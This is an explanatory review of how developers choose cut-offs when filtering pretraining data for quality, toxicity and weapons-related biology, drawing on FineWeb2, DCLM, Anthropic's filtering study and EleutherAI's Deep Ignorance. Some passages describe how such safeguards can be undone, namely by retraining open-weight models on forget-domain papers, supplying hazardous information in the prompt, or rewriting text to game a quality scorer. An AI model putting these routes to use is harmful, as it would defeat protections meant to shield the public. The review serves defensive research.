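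Some evidence suggests that labels reduce toxicity even when they aren't based on toxicity scores. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each document's source as a label. Its toxicity test follows Korbak and colleagues' procedure, with the same classifier and number of samples. Asking for text from English Wikipedia made the output less toxic, and it helped these models more than models from standard pretraining. So the benefit of labels in 2023 probably didn't come only from learning the classifier's quirks. But the later test used no harm threshold, so it doesn't help with choosing one.

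### Does the result hold for larger models?

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on larger models while varying the harm threshold for both methods. When a reader asked about models with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues replied that they weren't sure, but thought the steady improvement with more data might be weak evidence that the method would also work for larger models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) varies the keep rate from 3% to 100% at several scales, but it tests only filtering and aims to improve benchmark performance.

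The closest larger-scale test of labels also concerns quality rather than harm. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade documents from 1 to 5 and put a matching label, from "low" to "high", in front of each. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, labelling only the mathematics and code. Its average benchmark score was 48.7, against 43.1 for a model trained on the same documents without labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 50.2 with labels and 35.8 without.

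These labels differ from the good and bad tokens of 2023 in purpose, and they also covered whole documents and had five levels. Still, they raised capability in a model about sixty times as large, which removes the worry that labels might lower capability at larger scale.

The gain depended on including the label in the prompt after training. In a related experiment that continued training an existing model, Cui and colleagues found that without the label, their model did about as well as one that had never seen labels. Labels also helped less in finetuning, where the average score on one heavily filtered dataset rose only from 49.2 to 50.0. They suggest that earlier filtering had already removed most of the quality differences that labels could mark.

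## How are cut-offs for high-quality text chosen?

Developers usually choose a quality cut-off by fixing a score, fixing the share of text to keep, setting a minimum grade, or training small models at several cut-offs to see which does best. Filtering by any of these rules usually gives a better model for the same amount of training. But scorers measure quality imperfectly, and the text with the highest scores isn't always the best to train on.

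### Four ways to set a cut-off

Builders of multilingual datasets have often required a fixed minimum confidence score from a language classifier. For example, mC4 required 70% confidence in every language, and CC-100 required 50% (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025, *FineWeb2*).

The same cut-off can keep different shares of the text in different pools. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, used one classifier to score web text in several languages. In the French part of RedPajama2, a lightly filtered public corpus, the top tenth of documents scored above 0.217. In the German part, the top tenth began at 0.165, so the French cut-off would have kept less than a tenth of the German documents. A cut-off of 0.5, the midpoint of the probability scale, would have kept under 5% of the French documents, because the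 top twentieth began at 0.401.

Keeping a fixed share of the text avoids this problem. The developer can find the score at the chosen percentile from a small sample of the pool. Seto and colleagues mainly used a single file from each dataset, and they got similar cut-offs with 100 random files.

The best-known example is DataComp-LM (DCLM), a public dataset project from 2024 that kept about the top 10% of documents. Its classifier was trained to distinguish ordinary web text from two collections of good answers, one of them consisting of popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Seto and colleagues also kept about 10%, and say they set the cut-off to leave enough text for training. A figure like 10% may therefore partly reflect how much text a developer needs.

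DCLM keeps the top tenth of text that has already passed other filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran DCLM's filters on a random sample of Common Crawl. Rules about language, repetition and similar features left 13% of the tokens, and removing duplicates and applying the classifier reduced this to 2.1%. The full dataset contains about 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, or 1.6%. Keeping the top tenth of the raw crawl would leave about six times as much text, much of it worse.

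A minimum grade, such as FineWeb-Edu's 3 out of 5, is useful because the number corresponds to a written description. Developers can also use grades earlier, to choose examples of good text for training a classifier. For these examples, *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of models for phones and other small devices, used documents that a language model had graded above 4, along with textbooks and other selected material. The classifier was fastText, a simple program that takes much less compute to run than a large model. The developer still has to choose a cut-off for the classifier's own score.

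The fourth way is to train small models that are identical except for the cut-off, then compare their benchmark scores. FineWeb-Edu's cut-off grade of 3 came from such a comparison. The method requires tests on which small models do better than chance, and Penedo and colleagues found that many tests in languages other than English don't meet this requirement. For *FineWeb2*, they kept only 84 of 197 candidate tests, partly by checking that scores rose steadily during training and varied little between random seeds.

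Even with good tests, small trials can't locate a cut-off precisely. In one set of Arabic trials, a language-confidence threshold of 0.883 removed 5.0% of the text and gave a score of 15.4%. A threshold of 0.900 removed 5.4% and gave 16.1%. The filtered data differed so little that most of the 0.7-point gain is probably noise.

### Moving a threshold to another language

*FineWeb2* extends the English FineWeb pipeline to more than 1,000 languages. Training trial models in all of them would cost too much, and many languages have no suitable tests. Penedo and colleagues therefore ran trials in nine varied languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish) and looked for formulas to set the thresholds for the rest.

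They started with the language classifier's confidence score. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8. For Swahili, a threshold of about 0.3 worked well, although it removed 64% of the text. The formula they settled on uses the distribution of scores in each language:

threshold = median − standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

This gave a value in the best-performing range for seven of the nine languages. The value was too low for Chinese (0.74, when the best range was about 0.90 to 0.94) and too high for Hindi (0.68, when the best was about 0.48 to 0.56).

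FineWeb's hand-written rules were harder to transfer to other languages. One rule removes documents whose average word length is unusual. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more, so the English limits would remove the wrong documents. Penedo and colleagues compared five ways of setting a new limit.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose an English rule removes documents with an average word length above 8 characters. Across English documents, average word length has a mean and median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rule removes 2% of documents. In the new language, the mean and median are both 6 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The average word length is above 11 characters in 2% of that language's documents and above 8.5 in 10%.

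| Option | How it sets the new threshold | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| English value unchanged | Copies the English threshold | 8 |
| Distance from the mean | Uses the same number of standard deviations as in English: 6 + 3 × 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Same share removed | Removes the share that the English rule removes from English text, here 2% | 11 |
| 10% tail | Removes exactly 10% of the reference text | 8.5 |
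| Ratio of medians | Scales the English threshold by the ratio of the medians: 8 × 6/5 | 9.6 |

Except for the first option, the result also depends on which text supplies the statistics. Penedo and colleagues tried both Common Crawl and Wikipedia, which is cleaner. (For languages without a Wikipedia, they used a corpus built for training language classifiers.)

They divided the rules into three groups and tested each option on each group. They left out combinations in which a single rule would have removed more than 75% of the text in some language, and combinations that removed nothing. That left 207 trial models of 1.46 billion parameters, each trained on 29 billion tokens. Within each language they ranked the options by benchmark score, then averaged the ranks over the nine languages, so a lower number is better:

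| Group of rules | What the adjusted rules measure | Winning option and its source | Average rank | Rank with no filter | Average share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb quality | Line endings, lines per word | 10% tail, Wikipedia | 3.00 | 7.00 | 40% |
| Gopher quality | Word length, words without letters | Same share removed, Wikipedia | 3.22 | 6.33 | 47% |
| Gopher repetition | Repeated lines and phrases | Distance from the mean, Common Crawl | 2.22 | 6.22 | 26% |

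(Gopher is a 2021 DeepMind model whose filters many later datasets reuse.)

Reusing the English cut-offs for other languages worked poorly. In two of the three groups, they either failed the 75% rule or removed nothing. In the repetition group, they did better than no filtering but had the worst average rank of the six filtered versions. The English repetition limits presumably transfer better than the others because a page that repeats the same line fifty times is bad in any language.

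The choice among the other four options is less certain. A different option won in each group, and the ratio of medians won none. In the first group, the winner had an average rank of 3.00 and the runner-up 3.56. Ranks also don't show whether an option won narrowly or by several points. Every filter in the trials had a better average rank than no filter, which is a firmer result.

The "10% tail" option removed 40% of the web text on average. The 10% in its name refers to Wikipedia, and ordinary web pages break the same limits far more often. The share removed is also higher because a document can fail any of several rules in the group.

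The finished pipeline also worked well in languages that weren't used to design it. Penedo and colleagues added German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese, and models trained on their data outperformed those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages. Some datasets that specialists had tuned for a single language still did better, so a formula doesn't fully replace people who know the language.

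### What a stricter cut-off gains

Seto and colleagues studied a more direct transfer, using the same classifier to score text in different languages. They trained it only on the English examples that DCLM had used. Its input was an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. The embedding model gives similar numbers to texts with the same meaning across more than 50 languages, so the classifier could score French, German and Chinese text without any examples in those languages.

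They then trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on text from different score percentiles and tested them on six sets of science and common-sense questions. In French, accuracy rose by about 6% from the lowest percentile to the highest after 30,000 training steps. Accuracy in German also rose with the percentile.

Each model in this experiment was probably trained on a slice of text starting at its percentile, rather than on everything above it, as an ordinary cut-off would imply. For related bilingual models, Seto and colleagues compared the 30th, 60th and 90th percentiles and took roughly 10% of the data in total. Training on slices would explain why the French models outperformed training on unfiltered text only from around the 50th percentile, since a slice from the middle should be about as good as the average. If so, the rising curve shows that the score is informative over its whole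 range, but not how well a model would do if trained on the top 70% or the top 40%.

After 200,000 steps, French models trained on text above the 90th percentile beat those trained on text above the 95th by about one point. Seto and colleagues attribute this result to repetition, because the stricter cut-off left too little text for the run. But the repetition seems modest. A run of that length processes about 210 billion tokens, and they list up to 260 billion French tokens above the 90th percentile. The 95th percentile would leave half of that, or 130 billion, which the run would cover in about 1.6 epochs. The highest-scoring text may also have been too narrow. They tested the 95th percentile only in French, so a one-point difference is weak evidence for keeping the top 10% rather than the top 5% elsewhere.

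The evidence that filtering helps is much stronger. Keeping the top tenth raised French accuracy from 48.4% to 50.4% with RedPajama2 and from 51.6% to 54.2% with FineWeb2. The filtered model needed only 40,000 steps to match the unfiltered model at 200,000, a fifth of the compute. Penedo and colleagues found that their filters noticeably improved results in all nine languages. Mohri and colleagues, who argue against filtering when compute is plentiful, found that at low compute the unfiltered pool gave the worst results of any dataset they tried. Developers with ordinary amounts of compute therefore have good reason to filter, even if the best fraction to keep changes with scale.

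Much of the gain from filtering comes from simple rules. In the French results, *FineWeb2* text without any classifier filter (51.6%) beat the best tenth of RedPajama2 (50.4%). Seto and colleagues credit FineWeb2's hand-written filters and better extraction of text from web pages. A poor classifier may give no gain. When they trained a German classifier on examples from a cheap translation program, a model trained on the filtered text did no better than one trained on unfiltered text.

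### Why a higher score need not mean better text

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. A classifier's score may track quality well across ordinary web pages, but the most extreme scores may reflect something other than quality. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) showed early on that this problem matters for filters.

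Gao's scorer measured how much a page resembled OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. He made six training sets from Common Crawl, discarding a different share of documents for each, from 41% to 93%. Every set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter filtering required more of the crawl. He trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 13 tasks.

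Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern, and the model trained on the most heavily filtered data was almost never the best. The turning point differed between tasks, so Gao didn't expect the exact thresholds to apply to other tasks, classifiers or datasets.

To find out what the strict filters removed, Gao trained another classifier to recognise text resembling books. The share of book-like text stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, and then fell sharply. It should have grown as the filter tightened if the filter selected good writing in general. The share of text resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. The filter was apparently removing good text because it didn't look like the pages that Reddit users link to.

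That experiment is old, but Nait Saada and colleagues found a related problem with newer reference sets. They trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected by different classifiers. They then measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and their loss on the trusted documents that had defined "high quality" for the classifier. A lower loss means that the model predicts those documents better.

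Accuracy generally rose as the filters kept a smaller share of the text. The exception was a classifier trained to find mathematical web pages, whose strictest selection did worse, probably because it was too specialised. But the loss on the trusted documents usually fell and then rose as filtering became stricter. For two of the trusted sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the trusted documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered text, even though the filters were meant to find text like those documents.

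The reason lies in what the classifier learns. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of trusted and ordinary documents would give a document x this score:

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / [p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)]

Here p_trusted(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of document x in the trusted set and on the web. The score depends on their ratio, so a document that is rare in the trusted set can still score highly if it is even rarer on the web. Suppose a plain factual paragraph has a probability of 10 units in both places, and a worked logic puzzle has 1 unit in the trusted set and 0.1 on the web. The paragraph scores 0.50 and the puzzle 0.91, though such paragraphs are ten times as common as such puzzles in the trusted set.

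A strict filter therefore selects text that resembles the most distinctive part of the trusted set. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one trusted set into ten groups by score. As the filter tightened, models predicted the highest-scoring group better and the lowest-scoring group much worse. The highest-scoring group also resembled the ARC-Easy questions most closely, which explains how accuracy could improve while the average loss got worse.

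They suggest a separate test of whether a score measures quality. Clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should sometimes predict even messy text better than a model trained on the messy text does. They saw roughly this pattern when they made text worse by scrambling the tokens in some of the documents, but not when they sorted real web text by classifier score. They think the score mostly reflects style and subject matter.

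They also report that training on filtered data can beat training on the high-quality set itself, scoring 53.8% against 50.1% on their benchmark. For this comparison, the high-quality set was the top 20% of web text according to a first classifier, because the original trusted set was too small. The better model used the top 1% according to a second classifier, which was trained to recognise that 20%. The stricter cut-off may therefore explain the result as much as any advantage of filtering does.

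Accuracy fell under strict filters in Gao's study but mostly kept rising in the newer one. Repetition can't explain the difference, because Gao's training sets were all the same size, so a stricter filter didn't lead to more repetition, and the newer study avoided repeats. The choice of reference text and tests may explain it. Several of the newer study's trusted sets consist of questions and answers, and one was ARC-Easy itself, so strict filtering made the training text more like the test. Gao's reference set was general web writing, and his 13 tasks were more varied. A developer who picks a cut-off using a few question-answering benchmarks may therefore choose one that is too strict for other uses.

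Scorers that assign grades can also reward style. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) took 100,000 random FineWeb pages and instructed a language model to rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two other educational scorers rose even more. After rewriting, about 6% of pages (about 7% according to the abstract) went from a FineWeb-Edu score of 2 or lower to passing a cut-off of 3. That is a large share for a filter that keeps only about 9% of its pool by tokens. They warn that someone could exploit this weakness to get their own material into training data.

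Part of the increase may be deserved. A rewrite can turn a cluttered page into clear prose, which is probably better for teaching, and the model may not always have followed its instructions. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also found evidence that the original grades are too high. Three people graded each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a large language model's. The sample came from pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages. If the gap were that large for all pages, many pages at grade 3 would fail the same cut-off with human graders.

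The same study found that educational scores vary greatly by subject, with science near the top. A threshold of 3 or 4 therefore changes the mix of subjects as well as the quality of the writing. This matters little to a developer who wants a model to answer science questions, but it could hurt a developer whose users mostly want help with fiction.

### Alternatives to a hard cut-off

One way to rely less on an imperfect score is to let some low-scoring documents through. The developers of GPT-3 did this in 2020, and Gao used the same method. For each document, the filter draws a random number r from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones. It keeps the document if r > 1 − s, where s is the classifier's score. If the distribution starts at zero, as this rule requires, the chance of keeping a document is:

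P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)^α

Raising α makes the filter stricter. At α = 1, a document with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of being kept and one with a score of 0.9 has a 91% chance. At α = 8, the chances are 0.4% and 47%. Every document has some chance of being kept, so even a strict filter preserves some variety. This doesn't prevent over-filtering, as Gao's results show that accuracy still fell at the strictest settings.

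Another option is to repeat better documents more often. *FineWeb2* does this on top of a hard cut-off, in a step that Penedo and colleagues call rehydration. The pipeline removes near-duplicates but records how many copies each document had. It then applies the quality filters, groups documents by their number of copies, and calculates the share removed from each group. The remaining documents from the group with the lowest removal rate appear ten times in the final data. Those from groups with above-average removal rates appear once, and the rest fall in between.

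In French, pages with no duplicates and pages with very many duplicates both failed the filters more often than average. A page that a moderate number of sites have copied is presumably worth reading, while one on thousands of sites is more likely to be boilerplate. Rehydration generally improved the trial models. But the weights apply to whole groups of documents, so a page that barely passed the filters can appear as often as an excellent one with the same number of copies.

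## How are cut-offs for unsafe text chosen?

A cut-off for unsafe text is harder to choose than one for quality because unsafe text is rare. Even an accurate scorer may flag far more harmless documents than harmful ones, so a developer has to decide how much harmless text to remove. Two detailed experiments from 2025 suggest that developers can remove quite a lot of it with little effect on a model's general benchmark scores, at least when the filter targets weapons-related science.

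### How rarity lowers precision

Suppose that 1,000 of a million documents are harmful and a scorer catches 950 of them (95% recall). If it also flags 1% of the harmless documents (its false-positive rate), it raises 9,990 false alarms. Then 950 of the 10,940 flagged documents are harmful, so precision is about 9% and F1 is 0.16.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, the same scorer would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. The formula for precision explains the difference:

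precision = (h × recall) / [h × recall + (1 − h) × false-positive rate]

Here h is the share of harmful documents, which is 0.5 in the test set and 0.001 in the pool. The scorer would need a false-positive rate below 0.1% to reach even 50% precision in this pool.

A precision of 9% may still be acceptable, since the filter removes only 1.1% of the pool. The damage depends on which documents are false alarms. If all 9,990 came from the pool's 20,000 microbiology documents, the model would lose about half its training text on that subject.

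Catching the last few harmful documents means discarding many harmless ones. If a lower cut-off raises recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 5%, the filter catches 40 more harmful documents and discards 39,960 more harmless ones, or about a thousand for each extra harmful one.

If the score p were the true probability that a document is harmful, a simple rule would settle whether this is worthwhile. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful document and F the cost of discarding a harmless one. Removing a document makes sense if p × M > (1 − p) × F, which gives:

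cut-off = F / (F + M)

If missing an unsafe text is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off should be a probability of 0.01. In practice nobody knows how bad either error is, and scores are rarely true probabilities, so developers mostly choose a cut-off by how much text it removes or how it affects a trained model.

Rarity also makes recall hard to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 documents from this pool would contain only about ten harmful ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar problem with a rare fault in scanned documents, where the text-recognition model gets stuck repeating itself. Beam's developers sampled more pages from the groups most likely to have the fault, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection.

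The same method could work for harmful text, although the result can still depend on a handful of documents. In the invented pool, a developer might read 2,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring documents, so that each stands for ten, and 2,000 of the other 980,000, so that each stands for 490. If 80 documents in the high-scoring sample are harmful, the estimate for that group is 800. If the other sample contains none, the estimated recall for a filter that removes the top 20,000 is 100%. But one harmful document in that sample would add 490 to the estimated total and cut the estimated recall to 62%.

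### Anthropic's sweep of thresholds

Chen and colleagues, whose study at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared several types of scorer before choosing a threshold. They count six methods, though their list has five entries, two of which come in two versions:

| Scorer | How it judges a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless examples | Moderate |
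| Prompted classifier (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, checks the document against written rules | High |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | Compares how well an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text predict the document | High |
| fastText | A simple classifier looks at pairs of neighbouring words | Low |
| Name matching | Measures how densely the document uses names from a list of hazardous items | Lowest |

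The holdout-loss method compares how well a specialised model and an ordinary one predict a document. If the specialised model does much better, the document probably resembles the harmful text that model was trained on.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing the scorers, so they generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. The harmful ones were a "helpful-only" version of the model's answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the finetuned one at 0.94.

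Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pool would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the finetuned classifier for the main scan. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same amount of unfiltered data, and compared the results at different thresholds.

At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Chen and colleagues count only the accuracy above that level:

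relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's, as reported, and its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower. Both accuracies have a margin of ±0.4 points, so the fall is probably real, but the 33% could easily be five points too high or too low.

They scored harmless multiple-choice tests the same way. For prose and code they used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The score is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a filtered model with 1% higher perplexity scores 0.99. At 0.939, no harmless test showed a significant drop. More aggressive filtering mainly lowered scores in chemistry and biology, while the results for mathematics were too noisy to show a trend.

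Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the text the threshold of 0.939 removed. They also seem to have picked the threshold using the same tests on which they report the result, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. A bigger limitation is that the unfiltered model did only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The same filter might have a larger or smaller effect on a model that knows much more.

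### Why the scorer with the best F1 made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues also tried adding another scorer to the finetuned classifier. Adding name matching made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that name matching flagged. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter worse, even though this classifier had the best F1. The combined filter slightly raised accuracy on WMDP instead of reducing it.

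They suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic test documents, so F1 measured performance on the wrong kind of text. They also think that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, but that the finetuned classifier could learn it from examples. The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier, since versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote and judged the documents.

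How the steps are combined probably matters too. If the added scorer reviews only the documents that the main scorer has flagged, it can clear documents but can't catch any that the main scorer missed. Precision may rise, but recall can only stay the same or fall. If the added scorer wrongly clears most of the hazardous documents, the training data is left almost unfiltered, and the slight rise on WMDP may just be noise.

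F1 on a convenient test set is therefore a weak basis for choosing a safety filter. Chen and colleagues found the problem only because they trained models on the filtered data, which takes far more compute than testing a classifier.

### A blocklist followed by a classifier

A two-step filter worked much better for O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*. Their forget domain, the knowledge to keep out of the model, was biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They represented it with 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected. These papers and the test questions are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information. The retain domain was everything else, including general biology.

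The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data without further checks. The rest go to ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the forget domain. This design involves three cut-offs:

| What the cut-off applies to | Value | How O'Brien and colleagues set it |
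|---|---|---|
| Share of a term's uses that come from forget-domain papers | At least 40% | Tried several values on labelled documents |
| Blocklist terms in a document | At least two | Fixed rule |
| Classifier score | 0.0105 | Removes about 5% of the documents in the final training stage |

The blocklist consists of scientific terms that a large language model picked out from the forget-domain papers and then checked for relevance to biological risk. It still includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in plenty of ordinary medical writing.

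On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Those figures imply that it flagged about half of the harmless documents, most of which were general biology. Precision fell to 44% when the test also included web documents. It must be lower on the real pool, because forget-domain documents made up more than a third of the test set. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the web documents, but the classifier gave only 0.94% of them a score above 0.5. If scores above 0.5 reliably identify forget-domain documents, about one in nine flagged documents belonged to the forget domain.

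O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid the mismatch between training and test text that may have spoiled Anthropic's two-step filter. Most of their labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and news-style articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and a larger model had labelled, so that the training data included the kind of text the classifier would later have to classify.

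It also scores each long document in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk is above the threshold, which avoids the weakness of average scores.

### Why 0.0105 and 0.939 aren't comparable

O'Brien and colleagues' cut-off of 0.0105 looks extremely strict next to the 0.939 used by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. If both scores were true probabilities, the cost rule above would imply that O'Brien and colleagues considered a missed document 94 times as bad as a false alarm, and that Chen and colleagues considered a false alarm 15 times as bad as a miss. The second judgment is hardly plausible for weapons instructions.

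The scores aren't true probabilities, partly because they depend on the mix of examples in the classifier's training data. Suppose a classifier learns from equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents. A score of 0.939 then means odds of about 15.4 to 1 in that mixture. In a pool where only one document in 1,000 is harmful, the odds become:

15.4 × (1 / 999) ≈ 0.015

This is a probability of about 1.5%, so a threshold of 0.939 may remove many harmless documents. Chen and colleagues don't give the mix for their classifier, so the calculation is only an illustration. The share of text removed is easier to compare between filters than the cut-off score, and O'Brien and colleagues used it to set their threshold. At a threshold of 0.0105, the two steps removed 4.96% of documents in the final training stage. At 0.5, they would have removed 2.02%. O'Brien and colleagues avoided tuning the threshold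 much further because they worried about overfitting.

Filtering all the data in two steps took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. About half of this went to generating examples for the classifier. Scanning the documents took 0.25% of training compute, compared with roughly 3% if the classifier had processed every document, assuming that flagged documents are of average length. The blocklist reduces scanning compute this much because checking for words takes almost none and fewer than a tenth of the documents reach the classifier.

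### Effects on hazardous and general knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, the filtered web dataset. The final 50 billion included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. To keep the token budget the same, they trained the models on filtered data for slightly more than one epoch. In the final stage, they also replaced some removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, so that the models would still train on a similar amount of science.

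O'Brien and colleagues first had to repair their multiple-choice test, the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, and three language models could all answer the same 32% of the questions without seeing the question itself. The researchers removed those 32%. They also made a completion test, in which the model never sees the list of options and they compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer. Chance is 25% on both tests.

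| Filter on web text | Filter on final stage | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, completion | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only | Both steps | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both steps | Both steps | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both steps | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

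By Anthropic's measure, using the blocklist alone throughout removed 42% of the advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test and all of it on the completion test. Using both steps in the final stage removed 50% and 84%, respectively. These reductions are larger than Anthropic's 33%, but they don't prove that the filter was better because the models, data and questions differ.

The remaining multiple-choice accuracy may partly reflect the models' ability to spot plausible answers, since they did much worse without the options. Lack of practice with the format doesn't seem to explain the filtered models' low scores. After extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, a filtered model gained only about two points on the hazardous questions, about as much as the unfiltered model gained.

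The effect on general knowledge was small. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the blocklist alone, and to 44.8% with both steps in the final stage. Some filtered models have higher averages, mostly because of their scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. These averages may not be reliable, because O'Brien and colleagues report LAMBADA scores of both 47.1% and 51.9% for what appears to be the same unfiltered model.

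EleutherAI, which led the work, concludes in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. The evidence supports this for broad benchmarks, since removing about a tenth of the documents did little harm. It is weaker on how strict a filter needs to be, because the four filters all removed a fairly large share of the text and gave similar results. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the classifier's cut-off at 0.5, which removed only about 1% of the web documents, but they left it out of this comparison. If that model had done as well as the others, most of the false alarms would have been unnecessary.

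The two-step filter succeeded here, unlike Anthropic's, probably because its second step cleared documents much more cautiously. With a cut-off of 0.0105, that step removed more than half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged in the final stage.

### Retraining and information in the prompt

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and train it further. To test whether this would restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues finetuned their models on about 300 million tokens of forget-domain papers, for up to 10,000 steps. This was a hard test because the WMDP questions came from papers like these. According to EleutherAI, all the models improved, but the filtered ones remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one.

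O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that changes a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down on hazardous subjects. A small amount of retraining on papers about those subjects undid this protection. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid it, but didn't restore any hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. None of the ten earlier studies they list had tested a defence for more than 3,000 training steps.

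300 million tokens is little text, about 0.06% of what the models had already seen. Someone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run ten thousand. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data would be harder, since WMDP's papers and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to prepare. So EleutherAI claims that filtering makes models resistant to retraining, but doesn't expect this resistance to withstand unlimited good data.

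Filtering also does little to stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of forget-domain papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. Circuit breaking helped in this case, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood both retraining and having the information in the prompt.

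This matters most when a model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can use the same search tool may not need the model's help to find the information, although the model might still help them understand it. They also suggest that a company that keeps its models' parameters private could benefit from filtering its training data and giving trusted researchers access to a separate database of sensitive biology.

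The peer-reviewed version of O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the same filter and gives the same headline figures as the earlier version. Filtering may work less well against toxic or compliant behaviour, which depends less on specific facts.

### Who bears the false alarms

Filtering removes the most text from the subjects closest to the forget domain. O'Brien and colleagues looked at random documents that their filter had removed and found many biomedical and public-health papers, including a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease. Such papers may contain some hazardous knowledge, but a model for doctors or medical researchers would also need them.

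Other false alarms had almost nothing to do with biology. Even with both steps, the filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues found that discussion of the pandemic was a common cause of false alarms, and that most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless.

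The classifier also seemed prone to flagging harmless translation exercises as unsafe, perhaps because it was trained only on English. For example, it flagged a set of English sentences with French translations that included a passage on drought monitoring. If the same fault affected a multilingual pool, filtering would remove more harmless text in other languages than in English.

Broad benchmarks can easily miss losses like these. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are closely related to the filtered biology, and none is about the social history of the pandemic. A developer who checks only average scores might conclude that a filter did no damage even though it removed much of what the model would have learned about one subject.

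Toxicity filters can do similar damage to dialects and groups of people. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of the harmless documents in a pool, and a scorer flags 10% of the documents in that dialect but only 1% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is 1.09%, which almost completely hides the problem. A developer has to measure the false-positive rate separately for each dialect or group to find it.

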